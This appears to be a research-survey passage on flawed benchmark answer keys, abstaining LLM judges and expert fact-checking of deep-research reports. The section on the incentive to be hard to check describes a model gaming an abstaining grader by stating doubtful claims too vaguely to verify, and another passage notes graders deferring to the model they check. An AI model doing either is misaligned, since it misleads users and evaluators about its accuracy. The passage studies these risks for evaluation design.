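On CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter problems, the reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions or their keys and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. The model's published score on another benchmark, CritPt, was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official key, so their physicists worked out their own solutions to 56 of the 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% against these solutions before the physicists changed any questions, which suggests that most of the difference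 came from the original grading.

Some failures were still the model's fault. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 each time.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case of a flawed key is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organizers offered $500,000 in prizes. Several leading models tried each question first, and it usually went to human reviewers only if the models failed to match the contributor's answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such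 questions, which reviewers then narrowed down.

This filter removes easy questions but keeps nearly every question with a wrong key, because a model that answers correctly won't match the key. A small error rate among contributors can therefore become a large one in the test. As an invented example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 submissions have a wrong key, and 48 of those pass the filter. If 143 of the 950 sound questions also pass, the total is 191, which is close to the published ratio of questions to attempts. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to 25% before human review.

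The share of questions with wrong keys also rises among the questions that models still fail. If a later model solves 90% of the 143 sound questions, it fails about 14 of them and is also marked wrong on the 48 with wrong keys. More than three quarters of its apparent errors are then due to the answer key.

Human reviewers were supposed to catch wrong answers, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports on an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports the results for 321 chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The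 other 20% depended on interpretation.

The organizers had expected some errors. They invited the public to report problems after the release of an early version with 3,000 questions, described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Scale AI then announced a "bug bounty" for significant errors. The bounty ended in March 2025, before FutureHouse published its audit.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts first checked each question and its answer, with help from models that tried to solve it eight times. When a question or answer was wrong but fixable, two teams separately proposed repairs, and a final group of experts chose between the repairs or combined them. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, either because the experts disagreed or because they lacked the knowledge to judge.

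Fewer keys were wrong than the 1,143 revisions suggest, since some revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders don't use. The models' scores give a better estimate. On text-only questions whose wording or key had changed, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2's went from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its score on all the text-only questions rose by about 10 points, about a quarter as much, which implies that roughly a quarter of them had a faulty question or key. Most of the other models' scores imply the same share.

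The revisions also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures how far its stated confidence was from its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. The model had seemed overconfident partly because the key marked some of its correct answers wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong link between a model's confidence and errors in the question or key, so developers could start a review with the questions where a model's confident answer was marked wrong.

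Experts can disagree about the corrections too. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what fraction of pieces should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. In theory the answer is 1, because the model assigns each piece the same probability both times. The original key gave a rate slightly below 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm, but an engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware.

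Ansari and colleagues also audited HLE's physics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 98 of them on every attempt, and the reviewers blamed the question or key for 86 of those failures, the grader for four and the model for eight. After they removed those 86 questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116.

That rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 86 questions on which a model scores 0 would raise 47.3% to about 82% whether or not the model had answered any of them correctly. The reviewers also didn't check the questions the model passed, and some of those keys may be wrong too. The finding that 86 of the 98 failures involved a faulty question or key is more informative, although some of those questions have no single right answer.

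### What a wrong key does to scores and training

If 20% of a test's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 80%. The wrong keys also shrink the differences between models. A model that gets 90% of the questions right scores 72%, and one that gets 80% right scores 64%, so a gap of ten points becomes eight.

Wrong keys can also reverse the models' ranking. They often contain mistakes that are easy to make, and a weaker model may make the same ones. If the second model matches half of the wrong keys, it gains ten points and scores 74%, two points more than the better model.

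A wrong answer key can cause training to reward the key's mistake. Suppose that in group-based training, seven of a model's eight answers to a question are right and the eighth makes the same error as the key. The seven right answers score 0 and the wrong one scores 1, for an average of 0.125. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely because it scored above the average, and the right ones less likely because they scored below it.

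If the key is wrong and all eight answers are right, they all earn 0 and the question has no effect. A random typing error in a key therefore does little harm, because the model will almost never produce the same wrong answer. The harmful keys contain a plausible mistake that the model already sometimes makes.

Wrong keys can also teach a model to decline questions it could answer. If 30% of the keys in a subject are wrong, and the model never matches a wrong key by accident, a nominal confidence threshold of 50% becomes an effective threshold of 71%, the same as at a coverage of 0.7.

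Ansari and colleagues warn that optimizing for flawed benchmarks could penalize correct reasoning, and they recommend training methods that tolerate some wrong feedback. They didn't train a model on the faulty keys, so the size of the effect in practice is still unknown.

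## Graders that search further or decline to give a verdict

Without an answer key, an LLM judge has to rely on what it remembers or can find. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a judge that tries its memory first, then a web search, and abstains if it is still unsure. They also wanted to guarantee that the error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a limit the developer chooses.

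The judge sees a question and a model's answer, and replies True or False. It works in up to three steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory, along with an uncertainty score. If the score is at or below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise a program searches the web for the question and shows the judge the titles and text snippets of the top three results. The judge gives a new verdict with a new score, which stands if the score is at or below a second threshold.
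3. Otherwise the judge abstains and flags the case for a person. (The study left out the human review and simply excluded these cases.)

The uncertainty score comes from the probability *p* that the judge assigns to the word "True" when it writes its verdict:

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the entropy of the verdict. It is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.33 when p is 0.9 and to 0.06 when p is 0.99. It is equally low when the judge is almost certain that the answer is wrong.

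A judge with a low score is certain but can still be wrong. One model answered that Steve Carell voices the surfer Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Judging from memory, Qwen3-14B accepted this answer and called it "a well-documented fact". It changed its verdict when given search results that named Johnny Depp. But the search runs only if the first score is above the threshold, so a judge that is certain and wrong never receives the results.

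### Setting the thresholds

To find out how far they could trust the scores, Badshah and colleagues used questions with known answers. They took 2,000 from each of four question sets, using a random half to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. For any pair of thresholds, they could count how many verdicts the judge would have given on the first half and how many of those were wrong.

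The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they used the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. It gives the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors.

Suppose a pair of thresholds lets 20 verdicts through and all of them are right. If the true error rate were R, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − R)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when R is 13.9%, so the bound is 13.9% and the pair passes a limit of 20%. If one of the 20 verdicts is wrong, the observed error rate is only 5%, but the bound rises to 21.6% and the pair fails. Ten errors in 200 verdicts is also a 5% error rate, but the larger sample lowers the bound to about 8%. To pass a limit of 5%, the judge would need at least 59 verdicts with no errors.

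The program tries every pair of thresholds and keeps the one that gives the most verdicts while its bound stays within the limit.

### How many cases the judge decided

The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers with an error limit of 20%. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google.

| Question set | Share judged, memory only | Share judged, with search | Errors among those verdicts | Share judged after the correction described below |
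|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

Searching made the largest difference on PopQA, where the judge was right 44% of the time from memory and 88% with search results. Its 12% error rate with search was below the allowed limit, so it never had to abstain on that dataset. When the limit was lowered to 10%, the share of cases it judged fell to 63% on TriviaQA, 87% on PopQA, 4% on HotpotQA and 2% on NQ-Open.

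The search results may account for less of the gain than the table suggests. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the second step with the same instructions but no search results. The judge decided 57% of the HotpotQA cases, compared with 5% from memory and 74% with real results, so most of the gain on that set came without new evidence. The researchers attribute the gains to the retrieved evidence, but in their text they count only the controls that reached 7% or less. They don't explain why the judge decided so many more cases with an empty search. One possibility is that a judge with nothing to support an answer rejects more answers, and a small model's answers to these questions are often wrong.

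A better uncertainty score also reduces abstention. When the researchers trained a small add-on to predict whether the judge's verdict was right, the share of HotpotQA items judged at the 10% limit rose from 4% to 44%. Many of the earlier abstentions were therefore caused by a poor uncertainty score rather than missing evidence.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof shows that if the developer fixes a pair of thresholds in advance, the chance that the true error rate is above the bound is at most 5%. But with 1,000 labeled cases there can be a million pairs, and a program that tries many of them and keeps the most permissive one tends to pick a pair whose measured error rate is low by chance.

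The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, the 20 faultless verdicts from the earlier example would show only that the error rate is below about 57%. The correction also lowers the share judged (last column of the table), from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open. It is too strict, because neighboring pairs accept nearly the same cases. Badshah and colleagues expect the truth to be much closer to the uncorrected figures. They use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, which therefore don't have the full guarantee.

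The average error rate over 100 random splits never exceeded the limit. But the guarantee concerns how often a single calibration goes wrong, and an average can hide those failures. With an average of 18% and a typical spread of one or two points, some splits probably had error rates above 20%, though chance in the test half could account for that.

The labeled cases must also resemble the ones the judge will later grade. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, fewer than half of the pages were the same, but error rates stayed below the limit. A change of model matters more. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from the larger Llama 3.1 70B at the same 20% limit, it decided only 47% of the NQ-Open cases and 48% of the PopQA cases. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the judge or the model under test requires new thresholds. The method is therefore awkward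 to use as a training reward, because training changes the model at every step.

A more basic limit is that the labeled sample contains only questions whose answers somebody knows. If a developer sets the thresholds on quiz questions and then uses the judge on claims about obscure people, the judge's confidence could be just as high while its error rate is much higher, and the developer couldn't detect this from the sample. Developers can't fix this by adding unsettled claims, because they would have to find out whether each claim is true before labeling it.

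The labels can also be wrong, because a small language model produced them by comparing each answer with an answer key. On NQ-Open with a 15% error limit, Qwen3-14B decided 56% of cases with labels from a language model and none with labels from exact matching. Because the limit covers both kinds of error together, a judge could meet it while making all its mistakes on correct answers.

### Abstaining with the evidence in hand

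An abstention suggests that the evidence was missing, and Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They ran a fact-checking system on 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. In the first part of the study, the system searched small collections that held only the evidence human annotators had used, so it nearly always found what it needed.

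A model with 9 billion parameters read up to eight passages, gave a verdict, and rated whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. A program then checked the verdict against several rules and changed it to "not enough information" if it failed any of them.

Of the 215 claims that the annotators marked as supported or refuted, 34 received a final verdict of "not enough information". In 33 of those cases, the judge had all the evidence. It abstained on 15 of these, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

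The judge sometimes abstained because it required stronger proof than the annotators did. One claim described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, and the evidence called it science fiction. The annotators took this as a refutation, but the judge didn't. FEVER and FEVEROUS would likewise give different labels to the claim that Shakira is Canadian. On real-world claims, the judge wouldn't treat a story's origin on a satirical website as evidence against it. In other cases it didn't take a simple step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. These explanations are tentative, because the researchers had Claude sort the cases and nobody independently validated its categories.

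The rules were meant to stop the system from asserting things it couldn't back up. This is what they did to all 293 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage ratings must match the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A second check if the claim reports what someone said | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflicting passages require a verdict of "conflicting" | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

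The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 on the 100 real-world claims and made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims.

The second check did the most harm. A list of reporting verbs triggers it, and the program read "states" as a verb in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)". The bug is fixable, but the overall accuracy score did not reveal it, and the judge appeared to be abstaining too often.

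The passage-rating rule discarded useful information. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that says the holiday honors them, rated it as refuting the claim, and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then wrote "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict contradicted the rating, the rule changed it to "not enough information". Taking the verdict from the passage ratings instead would have given the right answer in all five cases of this kind.

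Ten other runs, each with a different judge model reading fixed sets of passages, showed the same tendency. The judges each ended up with no decisive verdict on 17 to 82 of the 215 claims, and larger models didn't consistently do better. Across the ten runs, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. But nobody checked whether the passages were sufficient, so some abstentions may have been justified.

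All 293 claims had already been used to develop the system, and the main results come from one small model. Repeating the run also changed 20 verdicts, even though the judge received identical input. The comparison of verdicts before and after the rules avoids that problem because both come from the same run.

### When more searching doesn't help

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same claims against the whole of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. The system now had the opposite problem on the Wikipedia claims. Annotators had marked 65 of these "not enough information". The system agreed on 49 of them when it used the small collections, but on only 14 when it used all of Wikipedia, and it gave a decisive verdict on nearly all the rest. Abstaining was easy with the small collections because they often contained nothing on the subject, whereas Wikipedia usually has a page on it,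 and the judge seems to have treated related text as proof. The researchers didn't check whether some of these verdicts were well founded.

Letting the system search again when it flagged something as missing clearly produced no large gain in accuracy. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent made nearly nine model calls per claim, and the single search made about one.

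Further searching did seem to help in a study of scientific claims, where the evidence is spread over many papers. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, built a system called ProClaim that searches for papers, stores the relevant facts with a note on whether each one supports the claim, and uses that record to decide what to look for next. On 305 claims about how cells signal to each other, ProClaim matched the experts' labels 78% of the time. The same language model, given five abstracts from a single search, matched them 48% of the time. But ProClaim also used far more computing power and had different instructions.

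### Abstaining without fewer errors

An abstention is useful if the grader would otherwise have made a mistake. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested an agent that could search the web, look up academic papers and run code. The model, GPT-5.4, chose between "confirmed", "refuted" and "uncertain" itself, with no calibrated threshold.

The agent abstained on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest. Its accuracy was 91.6% if abstentions count as wrong. A simpler system with the same model and a web search gave a verdict on every claim and was right on 97.9% of them.

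Those percentages correspond to two errors for each system, although the agent withheld six verdicts and the simpler system withheld none. With only two errors, the simpler system must have been right on at least four of the six claims that the agent left open. Yang presents the abstentions as a safety measure for weak evidence and points out that five of the six claims relied on ordinary web pages, but so did most of the other claims. The test had only 95 claims and few errors to prevent, so it gives little indication of how the agent would do on harder material.

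### When an empty search counts as a refutation

Ai and colleagues let their system abstain only if it finds relevant evidence that is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting. If a thorough search finds nothing to back the claim, the verdict is "refute". They argue that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof, as in a statistical test, where researchers keep the null hypothesis until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They say a "refute" verdict is not "a metaphysical assertion that the claim is false".

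That rule is sensible for an editor deciding what goes into a database, but riskier for a grader, because a developer who sees "refuted" will conclude that the model made a false statement.

Their own data on nuclear physics show what can go wrong. The 85 claims say that a certain atomic nucleus has an excited state with a certain half-life, and 77 of them are true. Every system in the comparison received the same definition of "refute". The published scores allow a reconstruction of what happened:

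| System (all with Claude Sonnet 4.6) | True claims it supported | True claims it refuted | False claims it refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five abstracts from one search | 6 of 77 | at least 44 | 5 of 8 |
| ProClaim | 40 of 77 | at most 10 | 4 of 8 |

With five abstracts, the model usually found no relevant evidence and labeled true claims as refuted. Ai and colleagues saw the same tendency in biology and attributed it to shallow searching. ProClaim searched more thoroughly and made this mistake much less often, partly because it abstained on 31 claims.

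The earlier formula for silence tells us when the rule is justified. Assume that the grader never finds support for a false claim. An unsupported claim is then more likely false than true only if the coverage *c* satisfies

c > (2t − 1)/t

where *t* is the share of claims that are true. For the nuclear claims, t is 77/85, so a search would have to find support for about 90% of the true ones. ProClaim found it for 52%. At least 82% of the claims it didn't support were true, so even its more thorough search was no basis for treating silence as refutation.

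The result is different for a set of 101 claims about proteins, of which only 38 are true. Because most of them are false, an unsupported claim is probably false even if the search is poor. If half the claims in a set are true, any useful search makes an unsupported claim more likely false than true, but a grader needs coverage of about 89% to be 90% sure before calling it refuted.

A developer usually doesn't know either number in advance, but can roughly estimate both from a sample of claims with known answers, as long as those claims are about as obscure as the ones being graded.

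A lack of reports can also support a claim that something did not happen. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese benchmark in which annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages. One claim was that the Japan Meteorological Agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. The annotators were to mark such a claim as supported if none of the pages mentioned an announcement. This is reasonable because news sites would almost certainly have reported one, provided that the search would have found one of those reports. The same rule would be much less reliable for a claim that a small company had never changed its return policy.

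### Which claims go without a verdict

The share of cases judged doesn't show whether the grader left out the important ones. Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions, mostly about rumors that had circulated on Japanese social media. Annotators labeled each claim by its role in the answer. When the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" is a main claim. A claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary, and a claim that Japanese fire engines are red is irrelevant.

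The final label was "not enough information" for 29% of the claims, even though one annotator who found decisive evidence could outvote two who hadn't. The rate was about the same for main claims, which made up only a quarter of the total, as for supplementary claims.

An average answer had about eleven claims, so perhaps three of them addressed the question directly. Suppose a grader confirms the other eight and abstains on those three. The answer gets a perfect score because the grader found no errors in the 73% of claims it judged, even though it judged none of the claims that directly address the user's question.

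A claim's importance can also change which grader looks best. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers. With one web page as evidence, all six were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, although the gap was statistically significant for only three.

| Fact-checker | All claims | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
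| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |

Sonnet 5 has the higher overall score, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.1 has a clear lead on main claims and would be slightly ahead overall if each main claim counted twice. The right weight for main claims depends on the use, and there is no obvious way to calculate it, which is a good reason to publish the separate figures instead of one weighted score.

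The benchmark also showed that seeing the whole answer can keep graders from abstaining when they should. When the researchers included it as context for the claim, four smaller open models began to accept nearly everything. One of them, LLM-jp-4, marked 54% of the claims as supported when it saw only the claim and the key passage, but 93% when it saw the full answer, despite an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence. In effect, these graders deferred to the model they were checking. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less.

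### The incentive to be hard to check

If a score excludes the claims a grader abstains on, a model can raise its score by making doubtful claims hard to judge. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, of which 14 are true and six are guesses with an even chance of being true. If the model states all 20 precisely and the grader can settle every one, 17 will be right on average, for a score of 85%. If the model words the six guesses so vaguely that the grader abstains on them, only the other 14 count, and the score rises to 100%.

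This trick moves Yang's two accuracy figures in opposite directions. It raises accuracy on the judged claims from 85% to 100% but lowers accuracy with abstentions counted as wrong to 70%. Under the second measure, the model would do better to state its guesses plainly, but that measure also penalizes every unsettled claim, including true ones.

Under the first figure, vagueness can help even when the model is fairly sure of a claim. As with FActScore, any claim less likely to pass than the rest lowers the average. If the other claims in an answer pass 95% of the time, a model that is 90% sure of a claim gains by making it vague. This also has an advantage over leaving the claim out, because the answer still looks complete to a reader, or to a second grader that rewards detail.

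Reporting both the score and the share of cases the grader judged would show how often it abstained, but not why. The cause could be evasive writing or, as with LLMpedia, obscure subjects. None of these studies used an abstaining grader to train a model, so they don't show how readily a model would learn to write evasively.

A developer could also have people research a random sample of the claims on which the grader gave no verdict and add an extra penalty for the false ones, much as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* suggests for accepted answers. This only works for claims that a person can settle, so a model could still gain by making its guesses too vague for anyone to check.

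## Research reports graded with labels open to challenge

Sending a claim to a human expert helps only if the expert judges it correctly, which is hard to guarantee for the reports that "deep research" systems write. These systems, which OpenAI, Google and others offer, run many searches to answer a question and turn the results into a long report with citations. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take a specialist hours to check.

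*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists check such claims. The specialists missed many errors when working alone, but did much better when an AI grader disputed their labels and they had to decide which side was right.

### What a citation check misses

The easiest check compares each claim with the source the report cites for it. This measures attribution rather than truth, and it skips every sentence without a citation. In a research report, those are often the sentences in which the model draws its own conclusion from several sources. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing research agents, is one of several recent attempts to go beyond citations. It extracts statements from the whole report and looks for evidence on each one, cited or not.

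A cited source can also be out of date. An older fact-checking dataset includes the claim that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The accompanying abstract supports the claim, but Huang and colleagues point to newer studies with longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A citation check would pass the claim because it wouldn't cover the newer studies.

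Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, the judge must give each claim two verdicts. One depends only on the source the report cited, while the other can use all the evidence. The judge must not treat a failure to obtain a source as a contradiction.

Even a report with accurate citations can mislead if its conclusions overstate the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They took the main conclusions from each report and had one agent search the cited documents for support, while another looked for limits and counterevidence. A judge then scored how far each conclusion went beyond the evidence, and found a material overstatement in about a quarter of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol and in 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research, depending on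 the question set. The exact rates are uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's objections.

One reason may be that the agents rarely open the sources they cite. On one question set, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the full documents and told it to match its wording to the evidence, its share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Either change alone helped much less.

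### Specialists working alone

For DeepFact, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would check. The students wrote six research questions, received reports from three deep research systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They then checked about 40 claims per report, mostly claims central to the report or flagged as doubtful by an automatic grader.

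The specialists labeled each sentence as supported, contradictory or inconclusive (unsettled). A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was.

About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. To make a false one, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report and confirmed that the change had introduced an error, which is far easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. They modeled the changes on mistakes that research agents made in a pilot study. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance, they swapped the names of two papers, attributing each one's finding to the other. In another, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third sentence listed persistence among several factors behind language learners' listening scores, and the altered version called it the primary factor.

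For the true claims, they picked narrow ones, such as a specific statistic, that had an explicit citation. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each claim.

The specialists judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Because 120 of the claims were false, answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. The specialists didn't know the proportions, but the comparison suggests they were too trusting. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they accepted at least 33 false ones.

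The specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims was probably higher. Suppose they recognized 21 of the 23 true claims and 66 of the 120 false ones, which would give the same total. About 73% of the claims in the rest of the test set are supported, so with the same error rates the specialists would judge just over 80% of that set correctly. But they would miss almost half of the false claims, which are the ones a developer most needs to find.

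The hidden claims seem sound. About a month after the experiment, the researchers showed the specialists how they had made the claims, and the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

Adding a second expert may not help much. In the pilot study, annotators whose specialty differed even slightly often deferred to the first expert, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. An expert in training language models with reinforcement learning, for example, could struggle with a report on how such models use retrieved documents.

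### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues responded with a method called Audit-then-Score, which treats the answer key as something a grader can challenge:

1. Experts label the claims and give reasons. These labels are the first version of the benchmark.
2. A new grader, the *challenger*, checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
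3. An *auditor*, who can be an expert or another AI agent, compares the two sets of reasons. The label changes only if the challenger has the stronger case.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
5. The challenger's original verdicts are then compared with the new labels to give its score.

Suppose an expert had marked the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry as inconclusive. A challenger could submit the list of Nobel laureates, and the auditor would only have to read it. According to *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science article about the project, auditing is easier mainly because the auditor compares two concrete cases, while an expert starting from nothing has to find and interpret the evidence.

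In the experiment, the specialists audited their own earlier labels in three rounds, each with a stronger agent as the challenger. The researchers told them that both the agents and the labels could be wrong, but not how good each agent was.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Hidden claims labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
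| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85–86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the original labeling. The whole project, which also included 323 computer science claims, still took more than 400 hours of expert work.

A developer can save some of that time by auditing only a sample of the disputes. The researchers estimated the effect by replaying the experiment with some disputes left unresolved. Auditing half the disputes in each round still brought accuracy to 85.3% by the end, while auditing a quarter brought it to 76.2%.

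### Who convinced whom

The researchers also tracked how the specialists' answers changed on the hidden claims. The percentages match the first audit round:

| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
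| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The specialists accepted 32 of the agent's 40 valid corrections and rejected 19 of its 23 bad ones, showing that they weren't simply following it. The agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, so the audited labels were better than either the agent's or the specialists' own.

But an audit can only correct a label that somebody disputes. The specialist and the agent were both wrong on 16 claims, more than half of the 28 errors left after the first round. Stronger challengers presumably found some of these errors later. An error that every available challenger shares would stay in the benchmark.

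It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents' evidence. An expert who returns to a disputed claim has another chance to notice a mistake and knows from the dispute where to look. Huang and colleagues report no comparison in which experts rechecked the disputed claims without seeing the agent's arguments. Because a high share of the claims in the hidden set were false, specialists who merely became more suspicious would also have scored higher.

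### How automatic graders did

After the three rounds, the researchers used the labels to compare automatic graders. They combined contradictory and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category, as VeriScore does. All the graders in this table used GPT-4.1:

| Grader | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
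| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

SAFE and VeriScore, which judge claims from short search snippets, often answered "unsupported" when their searches failed. The published figures imply that roughly 60% of the test claims are labeled "supported", so a grader that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both. More than half of the claims they rejected were labeled "supported". The evidence tends to be spread across the source, as it is for some of Wikipedia's claims.

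The comparison is also somewhat harsh on these two graders. They judge atomic claims, but the benchmark labels whole sentences, so the researchers failed a sentence if the grader rejected any part of it. As with FACTS Grounding's all-or-nothing rule, the misses compound. If a grader has a 74% chance of finding support for each part, independent of the other parts, it accepts a three-part sentence only 41% of the time.

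GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team adapted to check claims, made the opposite mistake and accepted nearly every claim, often because it had found a source on the same topic.

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context and plans several searches. It summarizes the documents it finds, then goes back to them with specific questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search again before giving a verdict with reasons. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose to 87.2%.

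DeepFact-Eval can still stop checking too early. One report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts, and DeepFact-Eval accepted this because it found a paper that described an earlier study that way. A human expert checked the earlier study itself and found that it had used existing language models as judges, so the paper's description was wrong.

DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage in this comparison because it was the challenger in the second and third rounds. Whenever it persuaded an auditor, its verdict became the label it was later scored against. Its results on older datasets are somewhat reassuring. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it agreed with 159 of 188 labels, or 84.6%, and the researchers estimated its true accuracy at 94.7%. That estimate is generous because, as in *TheoPhysEval*, they rechecked only the disagreements.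 In the ten disputes that experts could resolve without knowing which side had given which reasons, they preferred DeepFact-Eval's reasons only four times.

The method is expensive. At December 2025 prices, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

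### Labels that drift toward the challengers

If a benchmark's labels change whenever an AI agent makes a convincing case, the labels could gradually come to favor the kinds of sources that agents search or the style in which they argue. Later agents with the same habits would then score well without being more accurate.

People are vulnerable to this kind of influence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective annotation, warns that reviewers may confirm a model's label because it is plausible, and that such labels can then distort the models' own scores. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of grading in education, describes evidence that a model's wrong suggestions can make annotators less accurate. The DeepFact specialists resisted most wrong suggestions, perhaps because they had already judged each claim themselves.

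Huang and colleagues acknowledge the danger and plan safeguards. They will publish a change log and tie every score to a specific version of the benchmark. They will keep measuring accuracy on the hidden claims, and experts will re-audit the benchmark once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, which would be 32 changes in the test set.

These measures should catch a general decline in quality, but the hidden claims mostly test for deliberately inserted errors, such as a swapped name or an exaggerated number. Labels on matters of judgment could drift without changing accuracy on the hidden claims, for example if agents increasingly accepted that a new method is "promising".

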